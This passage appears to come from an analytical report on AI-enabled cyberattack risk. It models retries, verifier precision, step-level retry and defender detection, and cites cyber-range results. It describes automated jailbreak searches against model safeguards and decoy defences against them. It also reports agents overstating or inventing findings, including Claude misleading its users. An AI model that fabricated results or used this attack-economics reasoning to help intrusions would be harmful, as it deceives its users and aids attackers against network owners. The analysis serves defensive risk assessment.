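Prices differ widely between models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about the same per success as Opus even if it succeeded only one-seventieth as often. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. But a low price helps only on tasks a model can do, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in The Last Ones.

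A dollar figure can go out of date within months even if the success rate stays the same. Irregular suggests that evaluators either repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts so that readers can apply current prices.

The cost of a run is easy to get wrong even when the number of tokens is known. One estimate put a 100-million-token run of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate applies the output price of $125 per million tokens to every token, although input tokens cost $25 per million. If all the tokens were input, the run would cost $2,500. The true cost before any discounts is between the two figures.

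Most estimates also omit setup costs. If an attacker spends $50,000 on software and preparation before the first attempt, the $224 in Irregular's example adds little to the total for someone who wants one success. Spread over 1,000 successes, the preparation adds $50 to each. A skilled group may run its agents more cheaply than the evaluator did, and a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup may pay much more. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for such differences.

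Labour can add more to the cost than computing, because an attacker may have to pay for it on every failed attempt. If each run of Irregular's first challenge needed $10 of a person's time, the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $812. Kassianik and colleagues count the model's tokens and paid outside services, but leave out computing infrastructure, storage and human analysts' time. Wei and colleagues count only computing, which Wei calls an imperfect but convenient measure in *The “Bubble” of Risk*.

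Refusals can also make cost per success misleading. In the comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $0.42. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, and those refusals cost almost nothing. Its success rate was 9.4%. An attacker couldn't count on buying more successes at that price, because the model might refuse the remaining challenges every time.

### Money spent without a success

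If a model never solves a task, the expected cost per success has no finite estimate, but the failures set a lower bound on it. After n failures, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Dividing the average cost of a run by 3/n gives the lower bound on the cost per success, which is a third of the total spending. If the failed runs cost $9,000 in total, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that a success under the same conditions costs at least about $3,000 on average. The bound falls to about $3 if the evaluator stopped after spending only $9.

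A report that a model "failed" therefore means little unless the evaluator also states how much it spent. Irregular wants that total to include spending on help for the model, such as tools and human assistance. The limit on each attempt also matters, because a thousand short runs costing $9,000 in total are poor evidence about a task that needs one long run. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around industrial control systems, within 100 million tokens. AISI noted that the model's performance on its ranges was still improving at that limit and expected further improvement with a higher one.

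The bound also applies only to the model tested, not to the next one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, while both newer models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start, so a real attack could cost much more. But within one generation of models, the same test went from having no finite cost estimate to being solved for about $50.

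## Knowing which attempt succeeded

An attacker who makes 50 attempts and gets one success still has to find it among the 49 failures. A verifier is anything that identifies which attempts succeeded. Benchmarks make this problem easy to overlook because they supply a perfect verifier, such as a flag or a hidden test.

Voting is a common substitute for a verifier. The user asks the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. At least one of 32 answers will be right 99.9% of the time, but the most common answer will usually be the wrong one, and asking more times makes that more likely. Brown and colleagues saw this on mathematics problems, where voting missed correct answers that appeared only rarely among 10,000 samples.

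### How many accepted attempts are real

Most verifiers outside benchmarks make mistakes. Suppose a share p of attempts succeed, and the verifier accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures. Accepted successes then make up pa of all attempts, and accepted failures make up (1 − p)b. Precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, is therefore:

- precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

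If 1% of attempts succeed (p), and the verifier accepts 90% of successes (a) and 5% of failures (b), then 10,000 attempts produce 100 successes, of which the verifier accepts 90. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 585 accepted attempts, or about 15%, are real successes. The verifier classifies about 95% of attempts correctly, but failures are so common that the ones it wrongly accepts outnumber the successes.

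The table shows precision for other values of p and b, with a still at 90%.

| Single-attempt success rate (p) | b = 5% | b = 1% | b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

More attempts don't change any of these figures. A hundred times as many attempts produce a hundred times as many accepted successes and accepted failures. The accepted attempts then almost certainly include a real success, but in the first example a randomly chosen one still has only a 15% chance of being a success. To keep precision at 90% when successes become ten times rarer, the user needs a verifier that accepts about a tenth as many failures. Someone who relies on a huge number of attempts that are each unlikely to succeed therefore needs a much better verifier than someone with a more capable model.

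Missing a success does less harm than accepting a failure. If the verifier never accepts a failure, its precision is 100% no matter how many successes it misses, and the user only has to make more attempts.

A rough verifier is also useful if a careful check follows it. At a 1% success rate, someone who checks attempts at random has to examine 299 for a 95% chance of finding a success. If the verifier in the example filters the attempts first, 18 careful checks are enough.

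Retrying until something passes can lower precision when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on half of its tasks and never on the others, and the verifier again accepts 90% of successes (a) and 5% of failures (b). With one attempt per task, 86% of accepted attempts are successes. If the user retries every task until the verifier accepts something, the share falls to 47%, because every impossible task ends with an accepted failure.

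Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem in programming. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to check which accepted programs worked. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

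They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty one that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten if faulty programs carried a penalty, and it could be zero if that penalty was greater than 1. No number of attempts can make the user right more often than the verifier's precision allows. This limit applies to newer models as well as the old ones tested.

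### Feedback in different domains

An attacker therefore gains more from repetition when they can tell quickly, cheaply and clearly whether an attempt worked. The comparison below is rough.

| Domain | Time to a result | Cost of a check | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software intrusion | Often seconds or minutes | Very low on the attacker's own copy | Usually high |
| Fraud | Minutes to weeks | Low | High for a payment, low for silence |
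| Political persuasion | Weeks, or never | High | Low |
| Biological and chemical work | Days to months | High | Success may be clear, but the cause of a failure often isn't |
| Office work | Minutes to hours | A knowledgeable person's time | Often a matter of judgement |

Intrusion gives attackers unusually good feedback. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, because it gives them access or information they didn't have before. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in its Atomic suite at least once. An attacker with similar goals, or a defender looking for flaws in their own software, could probably recognise those successes too.

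Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) argues that money can replace skilled labour on a task only if an agent can search for solutions unaided and a verifier can check them accurately, quickly and without a person. Writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, meets both conditions. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 working exploits for a previously unknown flaw, and a program checked whether each exploit could do something that the software should have prevented. Most challenges took less than an hour. Heelan is less sure about work inside a live network, where one wrong action can end the search.

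An agent's own report is much weaker evidence that an attempt succeeded than the result itself. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. Eight of the professionals reported only valid findings. Among the agents that reported anything, between 55% and 82% of findings were valid. The most accurate agent, a version of a system called ARTEMIS, had 9 valid findings out of 11, even though ARTEMIS includes a component for filtering out false ones. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login because the server had returned an "OK" message, but the server had only sent it back to the login page.

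Real attackers have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers using it, and sometimes invented them. Some of the login details it claimed to have obtained didn't work. The attackers had to check every claim, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle seems fairly small when claims are as easy to check as login details, which an attacker can test by trying to log in.

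A fraudster doesn't need to know in advance which of 1,000 messages is convincing, because the people who pay identify themselves. Silence is less informative, since the message may have been unconvincing or the recipient may never have read it. Success is harder to detect when the aim is to change political opinions. Clicks and replies arrive quickly, but they are poor evidence that anybody has changed their mind, so a campaign that tries fifty messages may never find out which one worked.

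### Biology and the limits of physical trials

Someone who asks an AI system for a plan in biology or chemistry can check it by asking an expert to read it or by testing it in a laboratory, but both are slow and expensive. Plans can also contain serious errors that a beginner may not notice. *Section 2*, a summary of tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6.

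Evaluators can score biology answers automatically, but only against an answer key that an attacker wouldn't have. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that Anthropic scored some long virology tasks by the best of five attempts. A beginner might not be able to tell the one good answer from four bad ones. OpenAI scored multiple-choice questions by consensus, taking the most common of 32 answers. A beginner could do this without an answer key, but the score may understate what an expert could find among the 32. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports gave too little detail about how they had tested their models, so readers can't always tell which conditions a score reflects.

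Developers still depend on people to judge a model's answers to the hardest questions. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, that conclusion rests mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and found its judgement and advice inadequate. An attacker who employs such experts can identify more of a model's good answers, but also has less need for the model.

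Physical trials allow only a few attempts, so k is small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten people attempted a three-day exercise in which bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI help succeeded, compared with three of the five with it. After two attempts, three people without AI help and four with it had succeeded. The second attempt narrowed the gap, but in groups this small one person accounts for 20 percentage points. Fifty three-day attempts in a row would take five months, and running them side by side would take far more people, space and materials.

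*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a larger trial with 153 beginners. Among those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Today's models are much stronger, so the trial is weak evidence of how much they would help. But it does show how many people repeated laboratory attempts could require. If each attempt were made by a new person with a 5.2% chance of success, a 95% chance of at least one success would require nearly 60 people.

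A failed trial also reveals little about the plan, because the person may have carried out a good plan badly. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of being right, and a beginner can carry out a correct plan one time in ten. After a failed trial, the plan still has about a 9% chance of being right, so the beginner can't easily decide whether to try the same plan again or ask for a new one.

### Giving the attacker false successes

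Defenders can also interfere with how the attacker checks which attempts succeeded. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) studies programs that search automatically for requests that get past an AI system's safeguards. Such a program sends many requests, and a second AI model, the judge, scores the replies. The attacker then manually checks up to K of the replies that the judge accepted.

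Most defences refuse the requests they detect, and a judge can easily recognise a refusal. In the worst case for the defender, every request the defence misses produces a harmful reply. If the defence misses a share p of requests and the judge accepts a share a of the harmful replies, the chance of at least one success in N requests is 1 − (1 − pa)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows.

Soosahabi and Namsani propose answering detected requests with decoys, replies that look cooperative but contain nothing harmful. If the judge accepts a share b of the decoys, the precision formula above applies unchanged. However many requests the program sends, the attacker's chance of success in one round of search is then at most:

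- 1 − (1 − precision)^K

For example, suppose p = 5%, a = 90% and b = 70%. Against refusals, an attacker who sends 100 requests has a 99% chance of success. Against decoys, precision is 6.3%, so an attacker who carefully checks one reply has at most a 6.3% chance of success, and one who checks ten has at most a 48% chance. The number of careful checks then limits the attacker, but one who can make many checks, or run many rounds, can still succeed.

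The decoys worked well in experiments with 50 harmful requests and two target models. One attack program, GPTFuzz, had real successes on 20% of the requests when the defence used refusals, and on 0% and 2% when it used decoys. The real success rate of a second program, PAIR, fell from 10% to zero. Against one target protected by decoys, GPTFuzz's judge counted replies to 48 of the 50 requests as successes, but none was a real success.

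The target models were small and old. A better judge might recognise more decoys, though a stricter one would also reject more real successes. Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study the effect on honest users whose requests the defence flags by mistake. Their analysis also excludes settings where the attacker can easily check every attempt directly from outside. Decoys of this kind therefore offer little protection against an intruder who can see whether a stolen key works.

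### Honest users need verifiers too

Repeated attempts help more when the results are easy to check. Both attacks and ordinary work include some tasks that are easy to check and some that are hard. An attacker who asks for a strategy for a long operation, like a manager who asks for a business plan, would find it hard to tell which answer is good.

Suppose an AI system writes an acceptable report on 10% of attempts, and an employee needs 20 minutes to check each one. Finding an acceptable report takes 200 minutes on average, so an employee who could write it in two hours would finish sooner without the system. If a program could check each report in a second, the system would save the employee nearly two hours.

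Mathematicians sometimes have such a program. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős and required solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With one attempt and up to $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A model may find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean, so this verifier misses some successes, but it accepts almost no failures.

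A weaker verifier leaves much more work for people. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind agent attempted 700 Erdős problems in December 2025, all listed as open at the time. An AI checker that read ordinary mathematical prose accepted 212 of the agent's answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of those, and they found 63 technically correct, or 31.5%. If the checker missed no correct answers, about 9% of all the agent's answers were correct, so an accepted answer was roughly three and a half times as likely to be correct as one picked at random from the full set.

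Only 13 of the 200, or 6.5%, answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. Many of the other 50 correct answers were trivial solutions to badly worded problems. The mathematicians spent the most time checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. A formal proof checker can't settle either question.

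## Keeping partial successes in multi-step attacks

If a verifier can check each step of a task as well as the final result, an attacker can keep the steps that worked and repeat only the one that failed. This weakens the common reassurance that an AI's errors multiply over a long attack. If an attack has m steps and the system succeeds at each with probability p, the chance that one run completes every step is p^m, the same formula as for all-k success. At 50% per step, one run in 1,024 completes a ten-step attack, on average.

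The formula is right only when a single failure ends the run, so it is wrong if the attacker can retry the failed step. It works for a scammer who sends 200 messages to one victim, because the scammer can't take back an unconvincing message.

### Restarting the task or repeating the step

Suppose every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, and let E_m be the average number of step executions needed to complete m steps. The attacker needs E_(m−1) executions to complete the first m − 1 steps and one more to try the last. With probability 1 − p that try fails and everything starts again, so E_m = E_(m−1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E_m. Solving this from E_0 = 0 gives:

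- restart after each failure: E_m = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^m = (1 − p^m) / ((1 − p) × p^m)

For ten steps at 50%, the sum is 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024, or 2,046 step executions.

Step-level retry means repeating only the failed step while keeping the steps already achieved. Each step then takes 1/p executions on average, so:

- repeat only the failed step: m/p

The same ten steps now take 20 executions, about a hundredth as many.

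| Steps | Success rate per step | Chance of a clean run | Executions with restarts | Executions with step-level retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 2,046 | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 19 | 11 |
| 32 | 50% | one in 4.3 billion | 8.6 billion | 64 |
| 32 | 90% | 3.4% | 281 | 36 |
| 32 | 99% | 72% | 38 | 32 |

The expected work grows exponentially with the number of steps if every failure forces a restart, but only in proportion to it if the system can retry just the failed step. Saved progress helps a system that succeeds at 99% of steps a little and an unreliable one far more. The chance of completing all m steps without a failure, p^m, is therefore most misleading for the systems it makes seem safest.

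An attacker may have only a limited number of tries. With at most r tries per step, or r whole runs, the chances of success are:

- step-level retry: (1 − (1 − p)^r)^m
- best of r whole runs: 1 − (1 − p^m)^r

With five tries, the ten-step attack succeeds 73% of the time with step-level retry and 0.5% of the time with whole runs. Extra work explains very little of this gap. Step-level retry takes about 17 step executions, while the five whole runs take about 10 because most fail at the first or second step. Even with 17 executions, whole runs would succeed less than 1% of the time.

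Longer attacks need few extra tries per step. For a 95% chance of completing ten steps that each have a 50% chance of success, the attacker must allow up to eight tries per step, and for a hundred steps, up to eleven. Real chains can also be short. AISI describes a five-step chain in a real cloud system that let an ordinary user reach other users' data, and one model found it for under £150 in tokens.

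The choice of formula matters to anyone who estimates risk by dividing an attack into steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each combining the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance that the necessary steps succeed and the damage that follows. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, though Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In any such model, a step's chance of success can refer to one try or to as many tries as the attacker can make. In the ten-step example, the attack's estimated chance of success is 0.1% under the first definition and 73% under the second.

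### What has to hold for progress to last

The calculation for step-level retry assumes that completed steps stay completed. This is true of some steps. For example, a flaw that an attacker has found in a program remains until somebody fixes it. Saving progress can also help an attacker even if it isn't possible after every step. If the attacker in the ten-step example can save progress only once, after step five, the average falls from 2,046 executions to 124.

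A failed try must also leave earlier gains intact. Some failures can send the attacker back to the start, for example by crashing the machine the attacker controlled. If one failure in ten does this and the rest are harmless, the ten steps take about 32 executions instead of 20. If half do, the steps take about 227. Retries on a live target can also expose the attacker, which is another way to lose all progress at once.

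Each step also needs its own check, and the verifier's errors compound across steps. The verifier from the earlier examples accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. At a 50% success rate per step, about 95% of the steps it accepts are real successes, but the chance that all ten accepted steps are real is only 58%. In an intrusion, a false success often becomes apparent when the next step doesn't work, but a wrong result at step two of a research plan may go unnoticed until the end.

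Finally, someone or something has to choose what to carry forward, because the record of a long run can exceed what a model can read at once. In its study of larger token budgets, AISI gave models a compaction tool that let them keep track of more of a run's history within that limit. Agents can also store findings outside a run. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI employees said that agents involved in an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face created a message board for information about weaknesses they had found.

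Keeping the wrong information can be worse than keeping nothing. If a summary records a false belief about the target, every later try starts from that belief, and the failures again have a common cause. An attacker does best to keep what an earlier try achieved, such as access to a machine, and discard the reasoning that made a later try fail.

### A person or a second model between the steps

Tests of autonomy usually require one system to complete the whole chain alone. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the first nine steps 90% of the time but never succeeds at the tenth. Its end-to-end success rate is zero, however often it tries. If a person does the tenth step, the model completes the other nine without a failure 39% of the time. If it can retry each failed step, it needs about ten step attempts on average to finish all nine. The test score of zero is accurate, but it is almost no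 guide to how useful the model would be to someone who can do the tenth step.

A second model can also complete a step the first one fails. If one model always fails at step four and another always fails at step seven, each scores zero alone, but together they can finish. This requires the models to have different weaknesses and the second to be able to use the first one's results. The research organisation RAND has observed one model building on another's progress.

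A human helper doesn't have to do much of the work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from a consultancy that works in cyber defence, describes AI systems that carry out much of an intrusion while people intervene only at critical decision points. The person might recognise that the agent has spent an hour on a dead end, or choose which of three partial results is worth pursuing. Either decision may take a minute, but the agent might never have made it correctly on its own.

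How much a person's help adds depends on which step the model fails at and whether the person can do it. A beginner may lack the same skills as the model, in which case the pair still fails. An expert is much more likely to have the missing skills, but could also have done more of the attack without AI. An evaluator can measure part of this effect by completing the step at which the model fails and letting the model continue.

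### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones tests how far models get through a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a network of about 20 computers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

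The range leaves out some of what makes a real attack hard, such as active defenders and penalties for actions that would set off an alert. It also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so AISI has in effect supplied the first stage, as a human helper might.

Later models did better, and so did a later version of the same model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says that testers used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the stronger version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported one fewer success for GPT-5.5.

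In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts. By then, four commercial models that run only on their developers' servers had also finished it, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
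|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

The steps come in a fixed order, so two runs that each stop after step 16 have both completed only the first half of the attack. An average of 16 steps therefore doesn't mean that two runs together make a complete attack.

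The same average can also come from very different runs. If all ten runs stop at step 16, something there blocks the model, and saving its progress may achieve nothing. If five runs fail at the start and the other five finish all 32 steps, the average is also 16, but the attacker already has five complete successes. To judge what saved progress would add, a reader needs to know how many of the runs that reached each step got past it.

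If a model had the same chance of getting past each of the 32 steps in a run, the published averages would imply that Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, finishes about 46% of the time, Kimi K3 about 25%, and Opus 4.6 about 22%. In ten attempts each, they actually finished 30%, 10% and 0% of the time. Chance could explain any one of these gaps, but all three models finished less often than the calculation implies. The later steps may be harder, or runs may slow down and use up their 100 million tokens before the end.

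AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Such a stall may mean that the model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step, or that it can't keep a long plan going. Restarting the model from its last good position, with a short summary and a fresh token budget, may get it much further if the problem is keeping the plan going, but it will fail again if it lacks the skill.

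Failures to keep a plan going seem to be common. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk of real operations. But a test that misses a model's inability to combine steps would, by itself, make an autonomous attack look easier than it is. The conclusion fits better when a person combines the steps, because single-task scores are then closer to what the person and model can achieve together.

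A model that has finished the range even once can get past every step on at least one route, so saved progress could raise Kimi K3's 10% success rate considerably. Saved progress matters less for the early Mythos Preview, since five full runs at a 30% success rate already give it an 83% chance of finishing at least once. The effect is most uncertain for models that never finished, such as Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, because we can't tell from their averages whether they were unlucky or reached a step they can't complete.

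### Steps that retries can't get past

Real steps are not equally hard. If step i succeeds with probability p_i and the attacker allows r_i tries at it, then:

- chance of completing the chain: the product of 1 − (1 − p_i)^(r_i) over all steps
- average executions without a limit: the sum of 1/p_i over all steps

If any p_i is zero, the product is zero, however many times the other steps are retried. A step with a very low chance of success has nearly the same effect. Suppose nine steps have a 50% success rate and the tenth has 1%. If each step is retried until it succeeds, the chain takes 118 tries on average, 100 of them on the hard step. With at most five tries per step, the chance of completing the chain is under 4%. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise it only to about 5%.

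The best argument against alarm at high scores on parts of an attack comes from ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known browser flaws, which divides the work on each flaw into milestones. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit but never reached the final and most serious milestone, where an attacker can take control of the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An attacker who relied on Kimi K3 alone would have made partial progress on many flaws without producing a working attack.

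A bottleneck can also hide whether a model could complete the later steps. When the early Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the control systems. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the later version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so within weeks the April score could no longer be taken as a sign of safety.

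An impassable step on one route also doesn't rule out another route. In Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, newer models found ways in that nobody had planted. A defender can rely on a bottleneck only if every route passes through it and no helper can supply that step for the attacker.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to find out which parts of real attacks hold attackers back. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They divided each into seven phases, from gathering information about a target to achieving the final goal.

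Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts estimated how many days a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each phase without AI, and how much the equipment would cost. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

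Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19%. Keeping a lasting presence on the target's machines took only 3%. These averages come from one or two experts' estimates per attack, and a single case can distort them. For example, the final phase cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it.

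A bottleneck here is an expensive phase, not a step with almost no chance of success. People overcame all these bottlenecks, since all 13 attacks took place. The analysis shows where AI could save attackers the most money. Even if AI made tool preparation free, the average attack would still need 64% of its former resources if nothing else changed. A tenfold reduction would require AI to help with nearly every phase.

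Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model of the time, on 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. The model could issue at most 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for writing malicious software, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting weaknesses. It often made small errors in long sequences of commands or kept trying minor variations of a failed idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI mainly let them work faster and on a larger scale.

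That conclusion is out of date. In Irregular's assessment, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. The tasks differ from those of 2025 and today's models have far larger budgets, so the scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. But exploiting weaknesses was the worst of Gemini's four skills and is now among Astra's best. Combining skills is still harder than using them separately, since Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's long scenarios.

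Evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, has barely improved, with Astra scoring 52% and Sol 51%. Even if most of the failures were due to chance, evasion would be poorly suited to step-level retry, because a failed try may mean the defender has noticed, and the attacker could then lose every step already gained.

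## When the target notices failed attempts

An intruder whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success will almost certainly succeed eventually if they can keep trying unnoticed. But if the defender notices one failed attempt in ten and then shuts the intruder out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the defender notices a failed one. Assume that detection ends the campaign, meaning the whole series of attempts on one target. An attempt can succeed, with probability p, or fail and end the campaign, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again, so only the first two outcomes decide the final result:

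- chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 1% and d = 10%, this is 1% / (1% + 9.9%), or 9.2%. The formula gives 100% if no failure is detected, and p, the single-attempt success rate, if every failure is detected.

| Single-attempt success rate (p) | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
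| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

Detection protects best against unreliable attackers, because they produce the most failures to notice. If a new model raises p from 1% to 10%, closer monitoring can't bring the risk back down to 9%, because even if the defender detects every failure, the first attempt still has a 10% chance of success.

The effective number of attempts is how many tries an attacker really gets before the campaign ends. If only success or detection can end it, the average is:

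- effective number of attempts = 1 / (p + (1 − p)d)

Multiplying the average number of attempts by p gives the chance of success. In the example, the average is 9.2, so an attacker who can afford 10,000 attempts makes only about nine. When successes are rare, the average is close to 1/d. A limited budget reduces it further. An attacker who can afford only five attempts makes four on average and has a 4% chance of success.

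Detection also makes retrying individual steps less effective. The ten-step attack with a 50% success rate per step is almost certain to finish if the attacker can repeat failed steps without limit. If the defender notices 10% of failed steps and ends the attack when that happens, each step succeeds before detection 91% of the time, and all ten do so 39% of the time. If the defender notices half of failed steps, the attack succeeds less than 2% of the time.

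In practice, d isn't constant. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AI agents attacking a test version of the institute's research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced monitor flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't give a detection rate, but a monitor that detects repetition makes each further try riskier than the last. A simple lockout after five failures does the same, and would leave the attacker in the example with a 4.9% chance of success even if nobody noticed the first four failures.

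### One target or any of a hundred

At the same odds, an attacker who needs one particular target has a 9% chance of success. An attacker who will accept any of 100 independent targets, and who tries each until success or detection, expects about nine successes and has a more than 99.9% chance of at least one. With 32 targets, the chance of at least one success would be 95%.

For the attacker with many targets, a success takes 100 attempts on average whatever the value of d, because after a noticed failure the attacker moves on to a different target. The attacker loses some targets to detection, about ten per success in this example. Expected cost per success therefore remains a good measure as long as new targets are plentiful and cheap to find.

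Irregular similarly contrasts, when discussing that measure, attackers who go after many targets with skilled groups, often linked to states, that want access to one specific live system. A failed attempt on such a system can permanently close that way in or have legal or political consequences, so these groups may need a high chance of success within a few attempts.

However, even a state-backed group may have many acceptable targets. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the Claude-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed targeted roughly 30 organisations. At the odds in the example, a group attacking 30 independent targets would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

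Uneven monitoring greatly helps the wide-net attacker. If half of the 100 targets notice 20% of failures and the other half notice none, the average is still 10%, but a patient attacker now expects 52 successes instead of nine, nearly all from the unmonitored half. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a pattern consistent with this. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors have had incidents involving attack agents since September, and that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. The NCSC concluded that organisations that neglect basic security now have less room for error.

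The 100 targets are independent only if they don't learn from one another. Suppose one detection in ten leads to a warning that lets every other target fix the flaw. The wide-net attacker then expects about one success instead of nine, and has a 50% chance of succeeding at all. If every detection leads to such a warning, that chance falls to 9%, the same as for the attacker with a single target.

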